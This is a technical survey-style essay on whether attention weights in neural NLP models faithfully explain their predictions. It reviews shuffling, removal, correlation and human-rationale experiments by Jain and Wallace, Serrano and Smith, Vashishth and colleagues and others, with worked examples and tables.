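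Serrano and Smith first removed either the hidden state with the largest weight or one chosen at random. Removing the one with the largest weight nearly always had the greater effect on the output, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties in weight. This is encouraging for attention weights as a measure of importance, but the two effects were often almost the same even where the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision but removing a random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed it. They think that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough, so the sentence with the largest weight can be relevant without being necessary.

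To deal with this, they removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the one with the largest attention weight, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, the decision should flip after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with two rankings based on gradients. The gradient here is how fast the model's confidence in its decision changes as one attention weight changes.

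Removing hidden states in order of attention weight usually flipped the decision with fewer removals than a random order, but often with more than a gradient ranking. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner than attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, it needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of all test texts. Many decisions also flipped only after most of the hidden states had been removed, even in models that weighted hundreds of words, and a set that large explains little about the decision.

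The encoder made a large difference. In the models with one attention layer over all the words, decisions flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states, so the classifier can lose most of those states and still reach the same decision.

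Removing inputs is still a common way to defend attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter in the debate and checks how predictions change without the sentences that have the highest attention scores. A change shows that those sentences mattered, but showing that they mattered most requires a comparison with removing other sentences, as in the experiments by Serrano and Smith.

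### Inputs the model never saw in training

Researchers also remove words from the text itself and run the whole model again. Two common scores are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only the highlighted words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If "terrible" is the highlighted word and the hidden states do not change, comprehensiveness is 0.89 − 0.59 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.89 − 0.95 = −0.06. Sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident with "terrible" alone than with the full text.

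A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues argued that if a model performs worse on such inputs, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. They preferred to remove the features from the training data as well and retrain the model. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the result describes the retrained model rather than the original, and it averages over many explanations.

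In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a model does not learn during training how to respond to inputs whose words have been replaced, so its response depends on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. They do not doubt that, for a single trained model, replacing the words causes the drop in confidence.

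One example is a classifier trained on single words. To explain its output for a word, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token that never occurred in the training data. Every explanation then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token, but no training example determined the second output. Readers expect the explanation to show what the model learned from data, but part of what they see is noise.

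As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also train the model on copies of the training texts with most of the words randomly removed, so that incomplete texts are no longer unlike its training data. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The copies have to be added before training, though, so this doesn't help someone who wants to test a finished model.

This criticism applies most directly to tests that delete words. It applies less directly to shuffled attention weights, which produce weighted sums that the classifier may never have received in training. If the output changes a lot after a shuffle, the unfamiliarity of the new weights may be partly responsible. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a very small change, so such a change strongly suggests that the order of the weights made little difference to that prediction.

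### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

The remaining test changes nothing in the attention layer. Jain and Wallace calculated two other importance scores for each word. One was a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the TVD between the outputs with and without the word. They compared each score with the attention weights by Kendall's τ:

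$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of words, *C* is the number of word pairs that both scores put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

With recurrent encoders, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes. It was about 0.44 for IMDB and 0.35 for SST. The results were similar for attention and leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

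When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Some of this agreement is built in. Without context, word *t* can affect the output only through its own hidden state, so its gradient has the form

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \propto \alpha_t \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

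and the attention weight is one of its factors. In a recurrent network, the word also affects the hidden states of other words, and the gradient adds up all those routes:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \propto \sum_s \alpha_s \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

The weight on the word's own position is then only one of many influences. The low correlations in recurrent models therefore arise largely because the encoder mixes words.

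Jain and Wallace admit that it is subjective how high τ should be before attention counts as an explanation, and they do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) raised further doubts about these measures. It compared attention with five newer methods for scoring the importance of words: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The comparison covered five datasets and two models, a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer called DistilBERT.

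Attention agreed poorly with all five methods, with average τ values between 0.01 and 0.32 for the LSTM and between 0.05 and 0.27 for DistilBERT. But on DistilBERT the five methods also agreed poorly with one another. Grad-SHAP agreed moderately with Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT, because the first method in each pair is based on the second. Every other pair had an average τ below 0.29. When established methods produce different rankings, low agreement with them is little evidence against attention.

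Neely and colleagues give two further reasons to stop using rank correlation for evaluation. Similar heatmaps can have very different rankings, because most words in a text matter little and their order is nearly arbitrary. In one of their examples, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ between methods was 0.01. They also question whether one correct ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

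Their results for the LSTM are less favourable to attention. On the two film-review datasets, the five other methods agreed with one another at τ values between 0.44 and 0.97, while attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. The gradient-based methods share some of their calculations, but LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered texts, agreed with them too. So for recurrent models on single-sequence tasks, which were central to the 2019 dispute, attention does differ from the other methods.

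Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, criticise the choice of statistic more than the comparison itself. In their invented example, two methods give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence and rank the other six words, whose scores are all tiny, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the scores, is −0.43, although any reader would say that the methods agree. Pearson's *r*, which uses their sizes, is 0.99.

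Pearson's *r* solves the problem of the unimportant words, but its value here depends on a single word. Without that word, *r* would be −1. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) rejects *r* for a related reason in a different setting, where two clusters of points can push it towards 1 even if the models being compared have no real connection. Using *r* also does not remove the disagreement. When Jukić and colleagues switched from τ to *r*, the agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT rose from about 0.1 to between 0.20 and 0.27, which is still low.

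Jukić and colleagues also hold that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This claim seems too strong. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word may barely change the output because the other remains, but the output may still be sensitive to small changes in each. Leave-one-out and gradients then give different results even though both are calculated correctly.

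Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations match human intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. Agreement with intuition, however, measures only plausibility.

### Which objections to Jain and Wallace succeed?

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and did not contest them. Their objections concern the shuffled and adversarial weights.

They argue that attention weights cannot be swapped arbitrarily, because the attention layer that computes them was trained together with the rest of the model. This argument succeeds against the claim that an adversarial attention map is as good an explanation as the original, since the model might never have produced that map. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this limitation. The argument is much weaker against the permutation test, because testing whether the output depends on the weights requires changing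 them while holding everything else fixed.

The argument that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong works as a reply to the adversarial search. A two-label classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to one number, so many sets of weights lead to the same number. A model may have had several sufficient reasons, and the heatmap may show one of them. But the argument doesn't work for the random shuffles, because nobody selected them to preserve the output. If most arrangements of the weights give nearly the same output, the arrangement in the heatmap can't have had much effect on it.

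Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text is partly justified. For the same difference in attention, the trained adversaries imitated the original model's outputs less accurately than Jain and Wallace's weights did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the original result a considerable exaggeration. They also concede that most of their own curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. For at least some datasets, coherent models can have very different attention weights and still make similar predictions. This shows that predictions do not determine attention, but because each adversary is a new model with its own encoder, it does not show how much the original model depended on its weights.

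They also wanted a baseline for ordinary variation, so they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, these models had quite different attention weights, which makes the adversarial differences there less impressive. For SST, the weights were surprisingly stable across models. This strengthens Jain and Wallace's case on that dataset, because retraining alone does not produce weights as different as the adversarial model's.

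The objection about the news datasets is a sound reason not to generalise from tasks that don't need attention. But it doesn't justify trusting attention heatmaps of news classifiers, which people may still draw and believe.

### Why the tests disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that the field had no consistent and formal definition of faithfulness. Each test therefore brings its own definition.

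| Test | What a result bears on |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the weights of a trained model | Whether the output depends on which word has which weight |
| Training with uniform weights | Whether the task needs learned weights |
| Searching for different weights with the same output | Whether the attention map is the only one that fits the output |
| Removing hidden states until the decision flips | Whether the largest weights mark what the decision most depends on |
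| Correlating weights with other scores | Whether the weights give the same ranking as another method |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the review with both "terrible" and "awful", the map is not unique, because the two words can exchange weights without changing the output. The output still depends on the weights, because it changes when they move to "was". By contrast, when all the hidden states are nearly the same, which a high conicity can indicate, hardly any rearrangement of the weights affects the output, and no ranking of the hidden states means much.

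Shuffling the weights can also change the output even when they rank the words' importance wrongly. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their hidden states contribute 0, −6 and 0. The probability of "positive" is 0.14. Over the six possible arrangements of the weights, the median TVD is 0.12 and the largest is 0.21, so the weights clearly affect the output. But the first word, which is the darkest in the heatmap, contributes nothing, and the prediction depends entirely on the second.

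Faithfulness measures also disagree about explanations other than attention weights. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six common measures and found that they can rank the same explanation methods in contradictory ways. It therefore judged the measures by how well they separate real explanations from random ones, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. This is a modest requirement, because a measure can pass this test and still rank the less faithful of two real explanations higher.

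## What happened when people judged attention maps before and after shuffling?

Vashishth and colleagues reported in 2019 that shuffling the attention weights of two models made most of their maps look senseless to people. Approval of the maps fell by 72 percentage points for a film-review classifier and by 76.5 for a model that answers questions about short stories. Accuracy fell by 7 points for the classifier, which still got most predictions right, and by 74 points for the question-answering model, which got most answers wrong. Someone who saw only the ratings could not have known that the question-answering model depended on its weights much more than the classifier did.

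### The ratings

Vashishth and colleagues wanted to reconcile two sets of findings. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, had found that altering attention weights often has little effect on a model's output. Other researchers had found that attention reflects grammatical structure and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Vashishth and colleagues suspected that the first finding depended on the task, because the evidence for it came mostly from text classification. They therefore collected ratings for one single-sequence task, sentiment classification of IMDB reviews, and one pair-sequence task, question answering on bAbI. An invented example in the style of bAbI is the story "Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden", with the question "Where is Mary?"

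For each task, annotators judged 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. The paper calls an attention map "meaningful" if annotators found its top three words relevant to the model's prediction, and splits the examples by this judgement and by whether the prediction was correct. The figures are percentages, and each row adds up to 100.

| Task and weights | Meaningful, correct | Meaningful, wrong | Not meaningful, correct | Not meaningful, wrong |
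|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB, shuffled | 9.5 | 2.5 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI, original | 97 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 63.5 |

Adding the cells gives the totals.

| Task | Meaningful, original weights | Meaningful, shuffled weights | Correct, original weights | Correct, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84 | 12 | 91 | 84 |
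| bAbI | 98.5 | 22 | 98 | 24 |

Half points are odd in a sample of 100, and they probably appear because two annotators judged every example and the paper averages their verdicts. That would also explain why the totals for correct predictions are whole numbers, since whether a prediction is correct does not depend on the annotator.

The most important result is that in 74.5% of shuffled IMDB examples, the prediction was correct but the words with the largest weights were not relevant. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film terrible, its acting lame and its writing bad. The prediction stayed the same when they moved the large weights to other words. Several words in such a review support the same label, and a recurrent encoder can also carry information from each into the hidden states of nearby words.

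In the same paper, shuffling lowered accuracy on the full IMDB test data from 90.7% to 85.6%. So there is a real effect of about the size seen in the two samples of 100, although their fall from 91% to 84% could easily be chance on its own. The bAbI sample is also typical of the paper's three bAbI tasks, where accuracy was between 93% and 99% with the original weights and between 26% and 30% after shuffling.

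### Did sensible maps go with correct predictions?

The cells also give the accuracy for each verdict separately, which the paper does not report.

| Task and weights | Correct when the map was meaningful | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 95% (of 84 examples) | 72% (of 16) |
| IMDB, shuffled | 79% (of 12) | 85% (of 88) |
| bAbI, original | 98% (of 98.5) | 67% (of 1.5) |
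| bAbI, shuffled | 43% (of 22) | 19% (of 78) |

With the original IMDB weights, a sensible map was a fairly good sign that the prediction was correct, but the weights on sensible words may not have made it correct. A confusing review can produce both an odd map and a wrong label, even if the weights don't affect the label.

The shuffled examples are more informative because shuffling places the large attention weights at random, so they only sometimes fall on relevant words. If a model depends on its attention weights, it should be right more often in those cases than in the other shuffled examples.

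The IMDB model was right for 79% of the shuffled examples whose maps people judged meaningful and 85% of the others. But the first figure comes from only 12 examples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 93%. One more correct prediction among the 12 would have raised it to 87.5%, above the figure for the others. These results therefore fit a model that ignores where its weights are, but they also fit one that benefits noticeably from having them on the right words.

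On bAbI, the difference is larger and in the expected direction, at 43% against 19%. The intervals, roughly 25% to 63% and 12% to 29%, overlap slightly, but a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if accuracy were unrelated to the position of the weights. This result, which comes from 22 examples, is the study's only evidence that connects the position of the weights with the output example by example.

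Even there, two other explanations are possible. In a very short story, shuffled weights are more likely to land on relevant words, and such a story may also be easier for the model. Alternatively, annotators may have rejected some maps that highlighted sensible words because the model's answer was wrong, though the paper does not say whether they saw the answer.

The second possibility matters for the overall bAbI ratings, since shuffling changed most of the answers as well as the highlighted words. Comparing only the examples with correct predictions removes most of this problem. Among those, annotators found 99% of the original bAbI maps meaningful and 40% of the shuffled ones. For IMDB, the figures are 87% and 11%. So annotators did react to where the weights were, although wrong answers may account for part of the overall fall on bAbI.

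The bAbI model was wrong in more than half of the cases where its shuffled map still looked meaningful. This is possible because the annotators judged only which three words had the highest weights, not how large those weights were. In the invented story, "Mary", "went" and "kitchen" would all pass as relevant, even if "went" now had most of the weight and "kitchen" hardly any. The classifier would then receive little information about the kitchen.

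### What altering the weights cost on other tasks

The ratings cover two datasets, but Vashishth and colleagues altered the attention weights of their recurrent models on twelve, counting the three bAbI tasks separately. In some experiments, they fixed the weights before training, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done with uniform weights. In others, they trained the network normally and altered the weights only at inference, when the model makes predictions.

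The table below gives the results for the recurrent models with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where they are BLEU. The last three columns give the change in points.

| Dataset | Score with learned weights | Trained with uniform weights | Uniform at inference only | Shuffled at inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-sequence** | | | | |
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
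| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| **Pair-sequence** | | | | |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
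| **Translation** | | | | |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

SNLI and MultiNLI are natural language inference datasets, and the two translation datasets are English–German. The researchers also tried random weights, which gave results within three points of those from uniform weights. They tested a second kind of recurrent model for each type of task and found the same contrast between single texts and pairs.

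On single texts, altering attention weights during training leads to a different conclusion from altering them at inference. Averaged over both kinds of model, training with uniform weights lowered scores by about 0.5 points, so these tasks hardly need learned attention. Making the weights uniform at inference lowered scores by 3.9 points, and shuffling them lowered scores by 4.2. A network that has learned to use attention therefore depends on it somewhat, even when another network could do nearly as well without it. Vashishth and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to training, which they say makes a model more robust to altered weights.

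They say that altering the attention weights had only a small effect on text classification. That is fair for SST and AG News but less so for IMDB and Yelp. On IMDB, shuffling raised the error rate by more than half, from 9.3% to 14.4%. On Yelp, the model with one attention layer over words and another over sentences did 10.7 points worse after shuffling.

The paper also gives averages for the relative loss from training with uniform weights: 0.1% for single-sequence tasks, 49.5% for pair-sequence tasks and 51.2% for translation. The last two match its tables to within rounding, but the 0.1% figure does not. Dividing each loss by the original accuracy and averaging over the eight single-sequence results gives about 0.6%. This is still far smaller than the loss on the other tasks, but the 0.1% figure is unreliable.

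### Why the losses on pairs of texts are so large

In the pair-sequence models, two separate recurrent networks encode the two texts. In natural language inference, the attention weights over the premise depend partly on the last hidden state of the hypothesis. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the prediction only through the attention weights.

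With uniform weights, no information about the hypothesis reaches the classifier, and training cannot make up for that. Accuracy fell to 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI, about what guessing among three labels would give. One would expect losses this large from any model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of them.

Question answering works the same way. The models follow those of Jain and Wallace, which put the weights on the passage and use the question as the query, although the paper's notation, read literally, puts the weights on the question. With uniform weights, the classifier in the invented bAbI story would receive an average of Mary going to the kitchen and John going to the garden, without any information about whom the question concerns. It could still learn to guess one of the places in the story. That may be why networks trained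 with uniform weights reached about 45% to 50% accuracy on bAbI, while normally trained networks fell to about 30% when their weights were made uniform.

The second pair-sequence model resembles the one by Rocktäschel and colleagues, whose original classifier also received the last output vector from the hypothesis. That vector should have allowed the network to learn something useful without attention. But when Vashishth and colleagues trained their version with uniform weights, its accuracy on SNLI was 33.9%, the same as the first model's, so their classifier apparently didn't receive the vector.

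These accuracy losses show that the predictions depend on the weights, but not that the words with large weights are the reasons for the predictions. In principle, a network could encode its answer in the position of the largest weight, using the first word of the premise for one answer and the last word for another. Shuffling the weights would ruin its accuracy, but a heatmap would not show which words of the premise supported the answer.

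For bAbI, the human ratings make such a code unlikely. Annotators judged the top words relevant in 98.5% of the original examples, which would be surprising if the network had chosen positions arbitrarily. Together, the ratings and the shuffling results support the conclusion that the weights fall on relevant words and that the answers depend on those weights. Vashishth and colleagues collected no ratings for SNLI, MultiNLI or CNN, so the two kinds of evidence can't be combined for those datasets.

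In translation, the decoder produces the output word by word, and uniform weights give it the same average of the source sentence at every step. That average still contains some information about the whole sentence, but in less detail. Networks trained with uniform weights scored 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k, a collection of image descriptions, compared with 31.3 for normally trained networks. On News Commentary, they scored 3.9, compared with 12.6. Perhaps an average preserves more of a short caption than of a long news sentence. When the researchers altered the weights of normally trained networks, BLEU fell below 2 on both datasets.

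Two other tests in the paper gave the same broad contrast. The first was Jain and Wallace's permutation test, again scored by median TVD. The output changed little on single texts, even when one word had at least three quarters of the weight, but changed much more on pairs of texts and in translation.

Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the word with the largest attention weight with that of removing a random word. For single texts, the two effects were similar even when the weights differed considerably. For text pairs and translation, removing the top word had a substantially larger effect than removing a random one. The paper describes this as a correlation between attention weights and feature importance, but shows it only in plots and gives no correlation coefficient.

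### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is a gating unit. They therefore conclude that the weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction.

They start from a gating unit that Dauphin and colleagues described in 2017:

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here *X* is the input, *f* transforms it, *g* computes a score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The gate lets almost nothing through where it is close to 0 and almost everything through where it is close to 1.

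To obtain attention, Vashishth and colleagues let *f* leave the hidden states unchanged, use the attention layer's scoring function for *g*, and replace the sigmoid with a softmax. Each hidden state is then multiplied by its attention weight:

$$g(h_i) = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i h_i = h_i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(g(h))_i$$

In this formula, *W*, *b* and *c* are learned parameters, and the only input is the text itself. In a pair-sequence task, the score also depends on the second text, and in translation it depends on the current state of the decoder. Vashishth and colleagues therefore argue that the reduction works only for single texts.

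Attention is a gate in a loose sense, but replacing the sigmoid with a softmax makes the words compete. A sigmoid gate depends only on its own word's score, while attention weights must sum to 1. With scores of 1, 0 and 2 for "plot", "was" and "terrible", the sigmoid gates would be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.88. If the score of "plot" rose to 3, the gate for "terrible" would stay at 0.88, but its attention weight would fall from 0.665 to 0.26.

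Accepting the loose sense does not imply that the weights explain nothing. If a gate shuts out every word except "terrible", it determines what the classifier can use, and a heatmap of that gate would explain the decision well. If every hidden state already contained the same negative information, the same gate would make no difference. The formula for the weights is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether a particular map explains a particular prediction.

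The supposed difference between one text and two also disappears for any single prediction. In the pair-sequence model, the vector that enters the score is

$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h_i^x + W_2 h^y)$$

where $h_i^x$ is the hidden state of word *i* in the premise and $h^y$ is the last hidden state of the hypothesis. For one given hypothesis, the term $W_2 h^y$ is a constant vector and plays the same part as *b* in the single-sequence formula. Attention over the premise is then a gate by exactly the same argument. A heatmap always belongs to one prediction, and so to one hypothesis. If being a gate made a map worthless as an explanation, the pair-sequence maps would be worthless too.

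The outputs of some single-sequence models, such as Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier, also depend heavily on attention. In Serrano and Smith's models, the encoder strongly affected how soon a decision flipped, although the attention layer stayed the same. Something other than the gating formula must account for these differences. They may depend on whether the evidence in the text is concentrated in a few words or spread over many, and on how similar the encoder makes the hidden states to one another.

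A weaker version of the gating argument is convincing. In a single-sequence model, the attention weights are computed entirely from the hidden states, which the classifier also receives, so the weights select from that information but add none. In a pair-sequence model of this design, the weights give the classifier information about the second text that it cannot get any other way. This explains why a network can learn to classify reviews without attention but cannot learn natural language inference without it. However, it only explains what each task requires, and a network that could have learned its task without attention may still rely on it.

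The accuracy results suggest that some attention weights did affect predictions. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses on single texts to damage to the gating mechanism. But if damaging the gate changes predictions, its weights are at least part of the explanation for them.

Their other evidence for the gate is the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which the largest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad". They see this as typical of a gate, which lets through words relevant to either sentiment. A human reader would probably choose only "great" as a reason to call the review positive, since "too bad" is about the home video and not the film. But the classifier may well have used both expressions, with "great" having more influence on its prediction. The map could then be an accurate record of what influenced the prediction, but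 shading cannot show that one word counted for the label and another against it. The same is true of heatmaps for pairs of texts.

### What the comparison cannot settle

Each type of task has only one rated dataset, and IMDB and bAbI differ in much more than the number of input texts. IMDB reviews are long, written by real people and often repetitive, with two possible labels. bAbI stories are short and artificial, and the answer depends on one to three specific statements. If a story mentions only once that Mary went to the kitchen, the model can no longer find the answer when the weight is moved away from that statement, whereas a reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so several times. The contrast in the ratings study could therefore come from repeated evidence as much as from the number of texts.

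Ratings of Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier would help to separate the two, because it reads a single text in which a few words seem to determine the answer. Ratings for SNLI would also help, because it is a pair-sequence task with natural sentences. The accuracy results for SNLI suggest that the contrast extends beyond artificial stories, but in those models uniform weights also prevent the classifier from using the hypothesis.

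Nobody rated the attention maps for translation, though a bilingual annotator could have judged whether the highlighted source words matched each translated word. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled weights in transformers, which substantially reduced accuracy even on single-text tasks, but they did not ask anyone to judge those maps.

The paper does not give the annotators' number, background or instructions beyond the question itself. Their high kappa values show that they agreed, but not what they took "relevant" to mean. In the film review containing "great" and "too bad", one reasonable annotator might accept the map because both expressions convey sentiment, while another might reject it because one of the expressions is not about the film.

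The study also records only whether each rated prediction was correct, so it misses changes in the classifier's confidence and can miss changes of label. The paper does not state whether the 100 shuffled reviews were the same as the 100 originals. If they were, the totals of 9 and 16 wrong predictions could reflect anywhere from 7 to 25 changed labels, because some errors may have become correct as others appeared. The TVD results make large changes unlikely for most reviews, but they come from the test data in general, not from the examples that people rated.

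With a TVD for every rated example, the researchers could have tested whether the maps that people approved of also affected the output. For example, they could have checked whether shuffling changed predictions more for the original IMDB maps judged meaningful or for those judged senseless. Readers can't work this out from the published cells, since a correct prediction with a meaningful map may or may not have depended on the weights.

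Later surveys repeated the conclusion with different degrees of caution. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) says that attention weights are interpretable when they are essential to the prediction and do not reduce to a gate, but adds that conclusions in this area are based on a few architectures and a specific set of language tasks. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that the weights agree with human evaluation in tasks with two texts but are not faithful explanations in tasks with one. The annotators found 84% of the original maps meaningful for IMDB, a single-text task, although this summary could easily suggest that people rejected the single-text maps.

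## Do models attend to the words people would choose?

Models attend to some extent to the words people would choose. On short restaurant reviews, one recurrent network gave its largest attention weights to roughly the same words that people marked as reasons for the label, and this match was almost as close as the match between one person and another. The match was weaker on longer reviews, and researchers found little match on pairs of sentences. These results come from the marking protocol, in which people choose words without seeing an attention map. The scores depend on the measure, the annotators and the instructions.

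### Four scores for overlap

An annotator reading the review "The plot was terrible and the acting lame" might mark "terrible" and "lame". A network's attention weights, from largest to smallest, might be as follows.

| Word | terrible | plot | acting | lame | was | and | the | The |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The AUC is the probability that a marked word has a larger weight than an unmarked one. Here, two marked and six unmarked words make 12 pairs. The marked word has the larger weight in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. In the other two pairs, "lame" ranks below "plot" and "acting".

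*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark and used three other scores. All three are based on precision, the share of selected words that the annotator marked, and recall, the share of marked words that were selected. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises both over the whole ranking. In the example, precision is 1 at "terrible", where recall reaches 0.5, and 0.5 at "lame", where recall reaches 1. The area, calculated in steps, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

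A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 on any text, but its AUPRC is close to the share of words that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.594 for random scores on short multiple-choice questions and 0.014 on long articles about clinical trials. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be worse than random on the questions but far better than random on the articles.

Token F1 and intersection over union (IoU) need a yes/no selection, so researchers must first decide how many words to keep. If *M* is the set of words selected from the map and *H* the set that the annotator marked, then

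$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

| Words kept | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top three | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Top four | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same map. For a single text, F1 and IoU always rise and fall together, but DeYoung and colleagues use IoU in a way that lets the two scores diverge. They count a selected stretch of text as a match only if its IoU with a human-selected one exceeds 0.5, so 0.49 is treated as no match and 0.51 as a full match. They then calculate another F1 from the matches.

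Choices like these can reverse a comparison. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested versions of a hate-speech classifier that differed in how they combined the annotators' marks for training. Which version looked much closer to people depended on the measure. The version trained on majority marks scored higher on AUPRC (0.745 against 0.239) but lower on IoU-based F1 (0.141 against 0.495) than the version trained on every word that any annotator had marked.

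Some researchers report only precision, the share of high-attention words that fall inside human rationales. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) reports it for 2,446 pathology reports, using the top 10%, 5% and 2% of words by attention. An attention map can have high precision while missing most of the rationale.

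### Restaurant reviews of three lengths

Sen and colleagues built the YELP-HAT (Yelp Human Attention) dataset from 5,000 reviews. Three crowd workers marked each review, which gave 15,000 human maps. Workers had to read the whole review before marking it, an order that had given slightly higher agreement in the pilot.

Sen and colleagues trained separate networks on reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words. They used two kinds of network, one that processed text only from left to right and one that was bidirectional, both with additive attention. They compared the attention weights with each individual human map, with the words that all three workers had marked, and with the words that at least one had marked.

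| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | | | |
| One annotator against another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network against one annotator | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional network against words all three marked | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Bidirectional network against words anyone marked | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| One-directional network against one annotator | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
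| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Bidirectional network | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| One-directional network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

On 50-word reviews, the bidirectional network's attention agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but the gap is probably larger than it looks. Annotators mark each word only yes or no, so comparing two annotators produces many ties, each of which counts as half. Attention weights are graded, so they can score higher by ranking words in the right order. Converting them to yes/no selections would usually lower their AUC.

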